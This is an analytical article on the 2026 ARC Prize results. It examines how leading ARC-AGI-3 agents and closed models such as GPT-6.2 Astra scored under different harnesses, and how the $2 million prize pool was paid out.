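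It isn't clear which team's entry Frieder's paper describes. The agent also scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, where four teams passed 85% in the final results, so it may well belong to one of those teams. No eligible entry scored above 72.56% on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. If Frieder's agent was eligible, its score fell by at least three points from the public leaderboard to the final ranking.

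### Inside a top-ranked agent

Frieder's agent learns a game by testing its ideas in short batches of moves. In ls20, it might suspect that the white plus turns the key, walk onto it, and check the figure in the corner before doing anything else. A false assumption wastes only five moves if the agent tests it in a batch of five, whereas a plan of 100 could use up several times the human baseline for the whole level.

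The agent then writes the result to a file. Its files hold the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and reusable scripts, such as one that finds a route between two points. The files remain when the agent fills its context and has to start a new one. This addresses the weakness that Lencevicius measured, if the agent writes down the right things.

The list of rejected ideas may be as useful as the list of rules. An agent that records only its successes can return to a wrong theory after its context is cleared and repeat the test that refuted it. Banwait's agent keeps a similar list of refuted rules.

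All the learning during a game happens in the context and these files. Unlike the best entries of 2024 and 2025, which adjusted their models' parameters on the static test puzzles, the agent doesn't adjust the model's parameters on the test games. The language model itself chooses what to explore, working through OpenAI's Codex software, whereas StochasticGoose was built around a separately trained system for this.

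The ARC-AGI-2 version works similarly. Several agents, each in its own workspace, write and test programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This similarity may partly explain why the same teams did well on both tracks, since a good coding agent can be adapted to either.

#### Fitting the model on one card

The uncompressed model is nearly four times too large for the card, so Frieder combined three methods to shrink it. The model is a *mixture of experts*, so much of it consists of small networks, only a few of which are active for any one token. Frieder removed some of these experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. The third method, quantization-aware distillation, trains the compressed model to imitate the original to recover some of the accuracy lost in rounding.

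Three-bit rounding alone would make the model fit, but removing experts leaves more memory for the games in progress. If all the parameters took three bits each, every tenth of the model that Frieder removed would free another 6.6 GB.

The system also keeps much of the history in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger than the card's but slower. This is practical because the model uses *sparse attention*, which reads only selected parts of the history for each new token, so the rest can stay off the card until needed.

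#### Getting more text out of nine hours

A coding agent stops constantly to run a script or make a move. If the server discards its state at each stop, it has to process the whole history again before the model can continue. Frieder modified the server to preserve that state. By Banwait's figures, Sarbloh's requests in one run came to 1.78 billion input tokens, and the server could reuse earlier work for 98.4% of those tokens.

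Frieder's system also saves time by having a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks together instead of producing them one by one. The gain depends on how often the draft is right, so Frieder trained the small model on records of the agent at work. Banwait used the same general technique, and it was the main change behind the jump from 0.27% to 5.14%.

The last component is reinforcement learning. As the agent plays, the server records the exact tokens it produces and the probability the model gave each one. Developers need these probabilities to train on old games correctly, because a model that has since changed might no longer make the same choices. Frieder used the records to train a second set of weights.

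For each track, only one of the submissions Frieder selected uses these weights. The ARC-AGI-2 submission loads them at the start, but the ARC-AGI-3 submission switches to them only for the last three hours. The late switch may be a precaution that lets the ordinary model make what progress it can before a model that plays differently tries the unfinished games. Some caution was reasonable, because Banwait had found that a model played worse after being trained on its own successful games.

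#### Which parts mattered

Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score, which depends on many choices working together. The evidence from other entrants mostly fits this. Makarov's layers added almost nothing individually, and Sarbloh improved through several unrelated changes. But a developer could be expected to reach the same conclusion about any system whose parts nobody had tested separately. The 75.56% score alone doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning or the rule files contributed. To find out, someone would have to run the agent repeatedly with a different part removed each time, and each full run takes nine hours.

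Sarbloh also had lasting notes, a list of refuted rules, code for planning and a fast server, but it still scored 59 points less than Frieder. These features, at least in Sarbloh's form, therefore aren't enough to reach Frieder's score. The remaining explanations for the gap include Codex, the heavier compression and the reinforcement learning, but Frieder may also have just done the same things better.

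### Where the agents lost points

Very different agents could get Tufa Labs' score of 72.56%. An agent would score about that much if it completed every level but took 17% more moves than the human baseline on each, or if it played 40 of the 55 games perfectly and completed no levels in the other 15. The first agent would only need to use fewer moves to win the $700,000, while the second would still have to learn whole kinds of games.

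Banwait gives the best breakdown of lost points, for the public run in which Sarbloh scored 59.4%. It is probably closer to the second case.

| Cause | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Levels the agent never reached | 20.1 |
| Levels it reached but didn't complete | 9.2 |
| Extra moves on completed levels | 11.3 |
| Total | 40.6 |

Sarbloh lost 29.3 points on levels it didn't finish, or 72% of all the points it lost. About a third of those 29.3 points were on levels where it got stuck, and the rest were on later levels it never reached.

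When Sarbloh understood a level, it usually played well. On the typical completed level, it used 23% fewer moves than the human baseline, and it scored the maximum of 115% on 62% of completed levels. On levels where it got stuck, it typically restated its goal eight times, compared with once on levels it completed. In vc33, it declared the game unsolvable after 739 moves and then made another 1,240.

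Banwait attributes the unfinished levels to misreading the board, but this is an interpretation of the 72% measurement of unfinished levels. The constant changes of goal do suggest that the agent didn't know what it was supposed to achieve, but an agent can see every object correctly and still not guess what counts as winning.

Wasted moves were a smaller problem but not easy to fix. In a sample of 9,913 moves, 2,331 led back to a board the agent had already seen. Banwait tried stopping a sequence of moves whenever this happened. The model responded by sending more moves one at a time, and the number of completed levels rose only from 50 to 52 out of 97.

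The time limit probably lowered Sarbloh's score much more on the hidden games than on the public ones. If a Kaggle run covers 110 games, nine hours gives each game about as much computing time as each of the 25 public games would get in two hours (9 × 25/110 ≈ 2.05). In the first two hours of the public run, Sarbloh completed 97 levels, or about four per game. In a game with seven levels, the first four are worth 10/28 of the score, or 36%. The shortage of time could therefore explain a large part of the drop from 59.4% on the public games to 16.53% on the hidden ones, and the greater difficulty of the hidden games could explain most of the rest. More time would have brought diminishing returns, though, since Sarbloh completed only 46 more levels in the six hours after the first two, compared with 73 in the first hour alone.

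## Closed models that reached the human standard outside the contest

While entrants compressed open-weight models to fit on one graphics card, the foundation tested closed models over the internet on the 55 semi-private games. No prize money depends on these tests. The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 100% in November, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Astra scored only 70.3% in the setup the foundation uses to compare companies on equal terms.

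### The verified scores

The foundation now reports results from two setups. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the model maker's software condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at the launch | 0.5% | |
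| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first two scores come from the single official setup that the foundation used before September. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores. For the three later models, ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, confirms the higher figures, and the Standard figures come from Faisal's article on the December results. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2, but the 97.72% in *Results* is presumably that score, since it is far above the model's 81.2% on Standard.

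The list gives one score per model and omits the setup, so it is easy to misread. OpenAI's scores on the list rose from 7.78% to 99.95% in two months. Without the adapter, they rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Most other companies' models fell far short of this. On the list, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%. All three solved more than half of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's model solved 78.1%, so a model can be good at those puzzles and still do very badly in the games.

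People could follow the earlier models' failures move by move. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. A common failure was to recognize what a move did but draw the wrong conclusion about the game from it. In ls20, for example, a model might see that the white plus turns the key and conclude that turning the key is the aim. Models also sometimes dropped a correct idea, or kept a wrong one regardless of what happened next.

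### OpenAI's test of two settings

OpenAI suspected that the harness was partly responsible for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. That seemed oddly low on small grid games for a model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traces the problem to limits on what the model could remember.

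The model reasoned privately before each move, often at length, but the official harness deleted this reasoning once the model had moved. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but it had to work the game out again every turn. A model that had correctly guessed what a tile does could easily lose the guess one move later, which may explain some of the dropped ideas the foundation had noticed.

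The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold about 40 screens. That is barely enough for one slow play of the first level of ls20, and later levels are longer. By the middle of a game, the model had probably lost its record of how the first levels worked.

OpenAI instead kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

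OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result and used the article to recommend its newer programming interface to customers. But the explanation is plausible and fits the results of Lencevicius's experiment on dropping old messages.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other developers got much more out of the same model on the same 25 games.

| How GPT-5.6 played the public games | Score |
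|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, history condensed | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Bedi's agent | 100% |

Schema is a harness that has a model first decide which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a score of 98.98% with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

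Both Schema scores are self-reported, and both include retries. A cheaper configuration played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, a stronger one replayed that game and the researchers kept the better result. Retries can raise a score substantially even if the agent doesn't improve. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of finishing a game has a 91% chance of finishing it at least once in two independent tries. The foundation's human testers got one attempt per game.

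*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) presents an official scorecard for all 183 public levels. The scorecard is good evidence that the agent made the recorded moves, but it can't show how the agent knew which moves to make. Bedi released the agent with a software playground where agents learn from each other, and an agent that has learned about a game from another agent is no longer playing it for the first time.

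Developers can replay ARC-AGI-3's public games as often as they like, adjust their software after each failure, or train on recordings of people winning. ARC Prize argues that hidden games prevent memorisation, but this applies only to the hidden games themselves. The public games may also be easier. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games, though some familiarity with the public games could also explain the gap.

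The foundation therefore lists these results separately from its verified scores, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Scores and costs there vary widely. One system reached 78.4% for $1,040, and another reached 63.1% for $4,788.

The public results show that GPT-5.6, with enough help, could play these games far better than it did when it scored 13.3%. Nvidia makes the same point about Claude Opus 5, which went from 30% to 100% with Nvidia's AVO agent system. But the public results are weak evidence of how a model would do in a game that neither it nor its developers had seen.

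### How the foundation came to report two scores

At launch, the foundation tested frontier models with a short generic prompt and allowed no hand-made tools or settings tailored to one model. It reasoned that a general intelligence should handle a new task without an engineer preparing it first. The uneven results of the Duke harness seemed to confirm that engineered help would make the results harder to interpret.

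When OpenAI published its test in July, the foundation defended this policy, saying that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. The two sides also disagreed about whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the setup was less standardised than it looked, because it would have held back OpenAI's models more than Claude.

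(The Decoder's report was about OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the two settings, beat Claude Opus 5. The claim rests on comparing 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's verified 30.16%. If Sol's score fell on the semi-private games in the same proportion as it did with the official harness, it would be about 22%, which is below Opus 5.)

Five weeks later, the foundation published both kinds of score for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from either setup. The Standard harness may also have changed slightly. According to OpenAI, the July harness eventually dropped old messages, including notes. In the foundation's September description, the model keeps its chosen notes throughout a game. Such a change could account for some of the improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.

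OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports only the 99.9% score and calls the benchmark saturated. Buntz (2026) led with the lower score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Willison listed both scores side by side with their costs, which is the most useful way to report them.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

The foundation ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. These are the results for the four highest levels.

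| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Standard harness, going from medium to max effort raised Astra's score by 24 points and cut the cost by nearly half, although more thinking usually costs more. ARC Prize explains that Astra finished games in fewer moves at higher effort. Each move is a separate request to the model, so a game with hundreds of poorly chosen moves is expensive even if the model thinks very little about each one.

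With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra scored above 96% even with reasoning turned off, and credits the preserved memory. If that figure is right, the explanation is incomplete, because a model that doesn't reason has little reasoning to preserve. A fuller record of the game, or reasoning in the model's visible replies, might account for the score.

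The best adapter score came at high effort rather than max, which suggests that the differences in that column are mostly luck. The 1.3 points between 99.9% and 98.6% amount to less than one game out of 55. That gap hardly matters for a research result, but it would matter a lot for a prize that requires 100%, since OpenAI's headline figure is the best of at least four runs.

The scoring formula implies that Astra completed every level of every game in the 99.9% run and lost points only by making extra moves. Levels come in order, so an unfinished game lacks at least its last level, which has the most weight. Even in a ten-level game, missing that level would remove 18% of the game's score and limit the total to 99.7%.

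Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must be for Astra with the adapter, because a model that did so well on 96% of levels could not have scored 62.7%. The median excludes people who got stuck, so Astra was outperforming typical successful players.

The foundation also looked at how Astra kept track of what it had learned. Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented shorthand for the state of the board and for its plans. A hypothetical note for ls20 might record the key as three values, for shape, colour and orientation, with a rule that the white plus advances the third value by one. A few symbols can replace dozens of screens, and the model can plan using the symbols instead of rereading the grids. Good notes should help most with the Standard harness, where they are all the model has left of its earlier thinking.

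### Which setup is the fairer test

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) correctly attributes Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% to the adapter, the software around the model, but this explains only part of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed history, in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3% on games that were probably easier. Astra's model must therefore account for most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9%.

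The adapter also differs from Schema and the Duke harness in the help it gives. It only preserves the model's reasoning, as ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding software, Codex, already do. It contains no advice about grids, no search tool and no instruction to write programs. The foundation originally objected to software aimed at the benchmark, an objection that doesn't really apply here.

A comparison with people also supports using the adapter. The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, while models in the official setup did not. ARC Prize maintains that humans and AI received identical information and that neither had an informational advantage, but this is true only before the first move. Nobody tested how well people play when they forget their reasoning after every key press and have only a short note to go on, though they would surely do much worse.

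The Standard harness gives every model the same memory system. With the adapter, each company supplies its own way of storing and condensing the past, so the score partly depends on that company's engineering. The foundation also can't read the stored reasoning that the model carries from one move to the next. These are reasons to prefer the Standard harness for comparing the companies' models rather than their products.

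But the same conditions affect models differently. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are practically tied with the adapter, at 97.7% and 97.5%, but 31 points apart on Standard. The Standard score therefore depends heavily on how well a model handles losing its reasoning, which may reflect its maker's training methods more than its ability to learn a game. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill for long tasks, but it is only one part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

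The adapter is therefore the better test for comparing AI with people. The Standard score is better read as a measure of how much a model can do with notes alone than as a measure of its true ability without supporting software. A much smaller model can score higher with the right software. The compressed Qwen model that Frieder ran on a single card scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, five points above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, though the two were tested on different hidden games.

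### Has AI matched untrained humans?

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the human standard in the number of moves. Its score of 100% means that on each of the 55 semi-private games it finished every level and used no more moves than the typical person who finished them, allowing for some slow levels offset by fast ones. In September, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, had said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that GPT-6 Astra had in effect reached human performance on this benchmark.

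If "untrained humans" means the average tester, AI matched them earlier. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which is within momom2's range of 40% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, both above 48%. The comparison is rough because these two scores come from hidden games, where the average person may do better or worse. Still, the average tester's score is closer than 100% to the ordinary meaning of "matches untrained humans".

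The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation's fees and bonuses for human testers came to roughly $25 per attempt. Even allowing for the many failed attempts, people were several times cheaper. RHAE also leaves out thinking time. The claim that AI learns these games as efficiently as people therefore holds only if efficiency is measured by the number of moves.

It is less certain how new the games were to the models. The semi-private games are hidden from the public, but every test sends them to a company's servers. GPT-6 Astra alone ran through the set at least eight times, once at each of the table's four effort levels in each of two setups, and OpenAI's models had also been tested on it in the spring and in July. Nothing in the foundation's reports suggests that a company kept the games or trained on them. A perfect score on the fully private games, which have never left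 the contest, would settle the question, but the foundation can't run a closed model on them without giving up the secrecy that makes them valuable.

A developer could also prepare a model without seeing any hidden game. The 25 public games have been available since March, and a company could have AI write thousands of new ones in the same style. Training on these would teach a model what to look for, which no human tester knew. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles before the model set its record in 2024, so such preparation is plausible. A rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is about what such training might produce.

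The rise is also about what one might expect if models simply got better at long, unfamiliar tasks, and there is independent evidence that they did. The foundation connects the game results with the year's advances in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and argues that both draw on the same abilities to explore, plan and remember (as reported in Faisal's article). Practice on grid games wouldn't account for that proof, so general improvement probably explains much of the rise, but nobody outside the companies can say how much without their training data. The safest reading is that the best closed models now match people at learning games of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 can't test whether they would do as well with a quite different kind of game.

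### The prize conditions these models fail

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the score required for the $700,000 Grand Prize, but not on the required games, and it meets almost none of the prize's other terms.

| Condition | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| 100% on the 55 fully private games | 100% on the 55 semi-private games |
| No internet connection during the run | Runs on OpenAI's servers |
| Code and methods in the public domain | Closed |
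| Model available for others to reuse | Closed |
| One Kaggle machine, nine hours | Unknown; OpenAI keeps the model's size private |
| Entry by 2 November | Listed by the foundation under 17 November |

The other closed models also fail the openness and internet access rules, and their scores were too low. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and both Gemini 4 models with near-perfect results fell short of 100%, so none of them would have won even if the foundation had waived every other rule. Cost did not disqualify them, because the terms limit the hardware and running time but not the price per game. The foundation has also become less strict about cost in its own rankings. Its leaderboard page still has a rule limiting it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, the same limit that kept o3's 87.5% out of first place in 2024, yet the foundation presented Astra's $18,800 run as a state-of-the-art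 result.

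## Who was paid and what happens to the unclaimed $700,000

According to Faisal's article on the ARC Prize results, the foundation awarded nearly $1 million of the $2 million pool, including about $450,000 to one entrant, Yi-Chia Chen. Most of the money went to work on the older static puzzles. Outside the paper track, ARC-AGI-3 entrants had only $150,000 to share, because the foundation keeps the $700,000 Grand Prize until the next annual contest.

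### A much larger field

The two Kaggle contests drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, about six times as many of each as the single contest in 2025. Teams that entered both tracks, as Chen and Tufa Labs did, may be counted twice. The average team submitted about 12 entries, up from 10 in 2025, so nearly all the growth in entries came from additional teams.

The paper track received 708 submissions. It had received 47 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to ARC Prize's technical report on the 2025 contest. Faisal misdates the 90 to 2024. The foundation had also increased the money for papers from $75,000 in 2025 to $450,000. It is hard to tell how much of the rise in submissions came from the extra money and how much from better AI coding tools, which make it much easier to build an entry.

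### Advertised and paid

In the table below, the amounts paid for the bonus and in total come from Faisal's article. ARC Prize itself announced the first $37,500 of the milestone money. The other payments are listed on the assumption that the foundation kept to its advertised schedule.

| Award | Advertised | Paid | Known recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize | $700,000 | $0 | None |
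| ARC-AGI-3 top scores | $75,000 | $75,000 | Tufa Labs first, Chen second |
| ARC-AGI-3 milestones | $75,000 | $75,000 | Tufa Labs, Reki and Murad in June; three winners in September |
| ARC-AGI-2 progress prizes | $275,000 | $275,000 | Chen first, Tufa Labs second |
| ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize | $275,000 | $275,000 | Chen |
| ARC-AGI-2 bonus | $150,000 | $150,000 | Four teams |
| Top papers | $75,000 | $75,000 | Fox and co-authors first |
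| Outstanding papers pool | $375,000 | About $75,000 at most | Unknown |
| Total | $2,000,000 | Nearly $1 million | |

Chen's places are worth $75,000 and $275,000 on ARC-AGI-2 and $15,000 on ARC-AGI-3. An equal quarter of the bonus adds $37,500, for a total of $402,500. Faisal's total for Chen, which includes the paper track, is about $47,500 higher. The difference probably came from that track, although its $50,000 first prize went to Fox's group.

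Under the same schedule, Tufa Labs earned at least $152,500, including $25,000 from the June milestone. It got $40,000 for winning the ARC-AGI-3 track, less than the $50,000 it got for coming second on the older test.

Apart from the Grand Prize, the awards for outstanding papers paid out the smallest share of what the foundation advertised. The other awards add up to $925,000, which leaves about $75,000 for outstanding papers if the total was just under $1 million. If Faisal's total leaves out the milestone prizes, outstanding papers could have received $150,000, which is still less than half of the $375,000 advertised.

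The marking scheme may explain this. Judges give each paper up to five points on each of six criteria, and a paper must average more than 4.5 to share the pool. One criterion is accuracy, which ARC Prize bases on the linked entry's leaderboard score. A paper with no points for accuracy and full marks for everything else averages 25/6, or 4.17. If judges give only whole points, that paper would need at least three for accuracy, because two would bring its average to exactly 4.5. So a paper with a brilliant idea but a weak entry could win one of the three top paper prizes but couldn't share the larger pool. The foundation doesn't publish its marks, so outsiders can't tell whether few papers passed 4.5 or the foundation used its discretion to pay less.

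### The last payout for ARC-AGI-2

Chen's entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Tufa Labs came second, and two more teams passed 85%.

The foundation was going to pay at least $550,000 of this track's $700,000 regardless of the scores. According to ARC Prize's pre-launch terms, this was because the foundation could not keep postponing the award until somebody reached 85% in the track's last year. Its plan to roll an unclaimed bonus forward to 2027 would have been awkward, since there would have been no ARC-AGI-2 contest that year.

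The final terms awarded the Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution instead of the best score. They also gave more of the progress prize money to the places below first, which shared $200,000 instead of $75,000. Under the earlier terms, Chen would have received $425,000 for first place, plus a share of a larger bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Chen as winner of the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, which indicates that the top scorer also won the award for the write-up.

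The 85% threshold that Faisal gives for this Grand Prize was the 2025 rule. Under that rule, the four successful teams would have split $700,000 instead of $150,000.

ARC Prize had advertised the bonus as an award to the "first eligible solution" to reach 85%, but four teams shared it. The foundation either revised the terms or used its discretion. Sharing makes sense when the official scores come out together, because no team is clearly first. The ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize has the same wording, so the bonus is the best available guide to what the foundation would do if several agents reached 100% in the same year.

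### What the carry-over rule settles

Tufa Labs scored 72.56%, more than 27 points below the score required for the ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize. The track had no intermediate award like the bonus on ARC-AGI-2, and the winning entry would also have missed an 85% threshold.

If nobody wins the Grand Prize, it "will continue during the next annual competition", according to ARC Prize. The foundation therefore won't give the $700,000 to the best entrant of 2026 or divide it among the other awards. The rule doesn't specify the games, threshold, hardware or prize amount for 2027, or what happens if nobody wins that year either. The foundation also keeps the general right to issue more or fewer awards than it advertised. Faisal's account of the December announcement describes the prize as unclaimed and gives no terms for 2027.

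This most naturally means that the prize will still be for 100% on ARC-AGI-3, since it would be continuing on those terms. The foundation's history is less reassuring for anyone who plans to spend a year on these games. After the 2024 contest, it moved the Grand Prize from ARC-AGI-1 to the harder ARC-AGI-2. After the 2025 contest, it opened a new $700,000 Grand Prize on ARC-AGI-3 and kept ARC-AGI-2 for a final year with a track worth $700,000, the same amount that had gone unclaimed. If that track was the old Grand Prize under another name, the money stayed with the same test, but the foundation split it into ten or more smaller awards and attached most of it to other conditions.

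#### Games and threshold

The foundation could reuse the 55 fully private games if entrants have learned little about them. Under the pre-launch terms for the ARC-AGI-2 track, the semi-private puzzles determined the public standings and the private ones determined the final ranking. If ARC-AGI-3 worked the same way, entries were scored on the private games only once, after the deadline, and those games remain nearly as secret as before. New games would be safer but expensive, because each needs about ten human testers and the foundation discarded two thirds of its candidate games last time.

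A threshold of 100% looks more reasonable than it did in March. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the 55 semi-private games shows that none of them has a fault that makes the human standard unreachable. No perfect score has yet shown the same for the fully private games. Lowering the threshold to 85% would match earlier prizes, but winning would no longer show that a system matches people on every game.

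#### Hardware and starting point

An eligible agent could well win the prize in 2027 even if the foundation keeps the same games, threshold and hardware, because entrants will start from the published code of the 2026 winners and open-weight models will presumably keep improving. The last few points will be the hardest to gain. The foundation has changed the permitted hardware every year, and a card with more memory would make the same score easier to reach.

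#### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It targets the "invention gap", the organisers' term for tasks that require a system to create new ideas and not merely apply known ones. The last two contests opened in late March, so the new test could be ready just in time for the next contest.

ARC-AGI-3 might then get its own track, as ARC-AGI-2 did in 2026, or the foundation might move the $700,000 to the new test. One reason to move it is that the best closed models have little room left to improve on ARC-AGI-3. But the prize exists to produce open systems, and no open system has reached the target. Moving the money would also penalise teams that published their code in 2026 and expected another attempt at the same games.

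It isn't clear how a test of invention would use the present human standard. Ordinary people can finish a small game in a few minutes, but far fewer may be able to come up with a new idea on demand, and counting their moves would be an odd way to measure invention.

### Did the money produce open research?

Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rules exclude every team that keeps its method secret. A better test is whether other people used what the winners released, and by that test the record is good.

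The main example is The Duck, which all three September milestone winners built on. Publication also allowed Banwait to compare The Duck with Sarbloh on equal terms, which nobody can do with a closed competitor. Reki's developers also put switches in their code so that anyone can turn off one feature and measure the difference.

Researchers have also reused the 2025 winner, NVARC. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* thanks its developers for releasing their weights and code. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC with AlexNot, their own program, which has no neural network. AlexNot searches for short, human-readable programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It gets through all 240 contest puzzles in under five minutes on Kaggle's machines, which leaves almost the full twelve hours for NVARC. The combination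 scored 31.53% on the public leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24.03% on the private puzzles, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. As independent researchers, Case and Danger could hardly have tried the idea if NVARC had stayed private. They released AlexNot under CC0.

Some of the year's ideas were also cheap to run. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The model Frieder used has more than 2,000 times as many parameters and scored 87.22% there. The small model's score is far from the top, but the foundation limits hardware in the hope of getting results like this, because a student could afford to repeat the work.

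It is harder to establish how much of this the prize money caused, because developers also share code for other reasons. *Kepler* (2026), a harness for ARC-AGI-3, adopts mechanisms from two earlier harnesses, Retrodict and Tycho, and credits both. Its references include OpenAI's price list for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its developers probably ran it with a closed model, which the contest excludes. They had little prospect of a score prize but published anyway. They also thank the foundation for its toolkit and official scoring code, which were free to entrants and may have encouraged as much open work as the awards did.

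The clearest effect of the money in 2026 was that Tufa Labs shared The Duck, the leading harness, with its rivals four months early. Without a June deadline worth $25,000, it would have had every reason to keep The Duck to itself until November. That amount isn't enough for every team, since MindsAI gave up $25,000 in 2024 to keep its method private.

Open systems ended the year much closer to closed ones. On ARC-AGI-2, Chen's entry easily passed the 54% that Poetiq's system had reached with a closed model in late 2025, at a small fraction of the cost. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs' 72.56% is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the Standard harness, but Tufa Labs chose its own harness, so the fairer comparison is with Astra's 100%. OpenAI's models had reached 99.9% by ARC Prize's September test, two months before the contest closed. No open system had matched that by the close, so open systems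 were at least two months behind.

Further progress also depends on companies continuing to release strong base models for free. If they stopped, $700,000 would be far too little to pay for a replacement.
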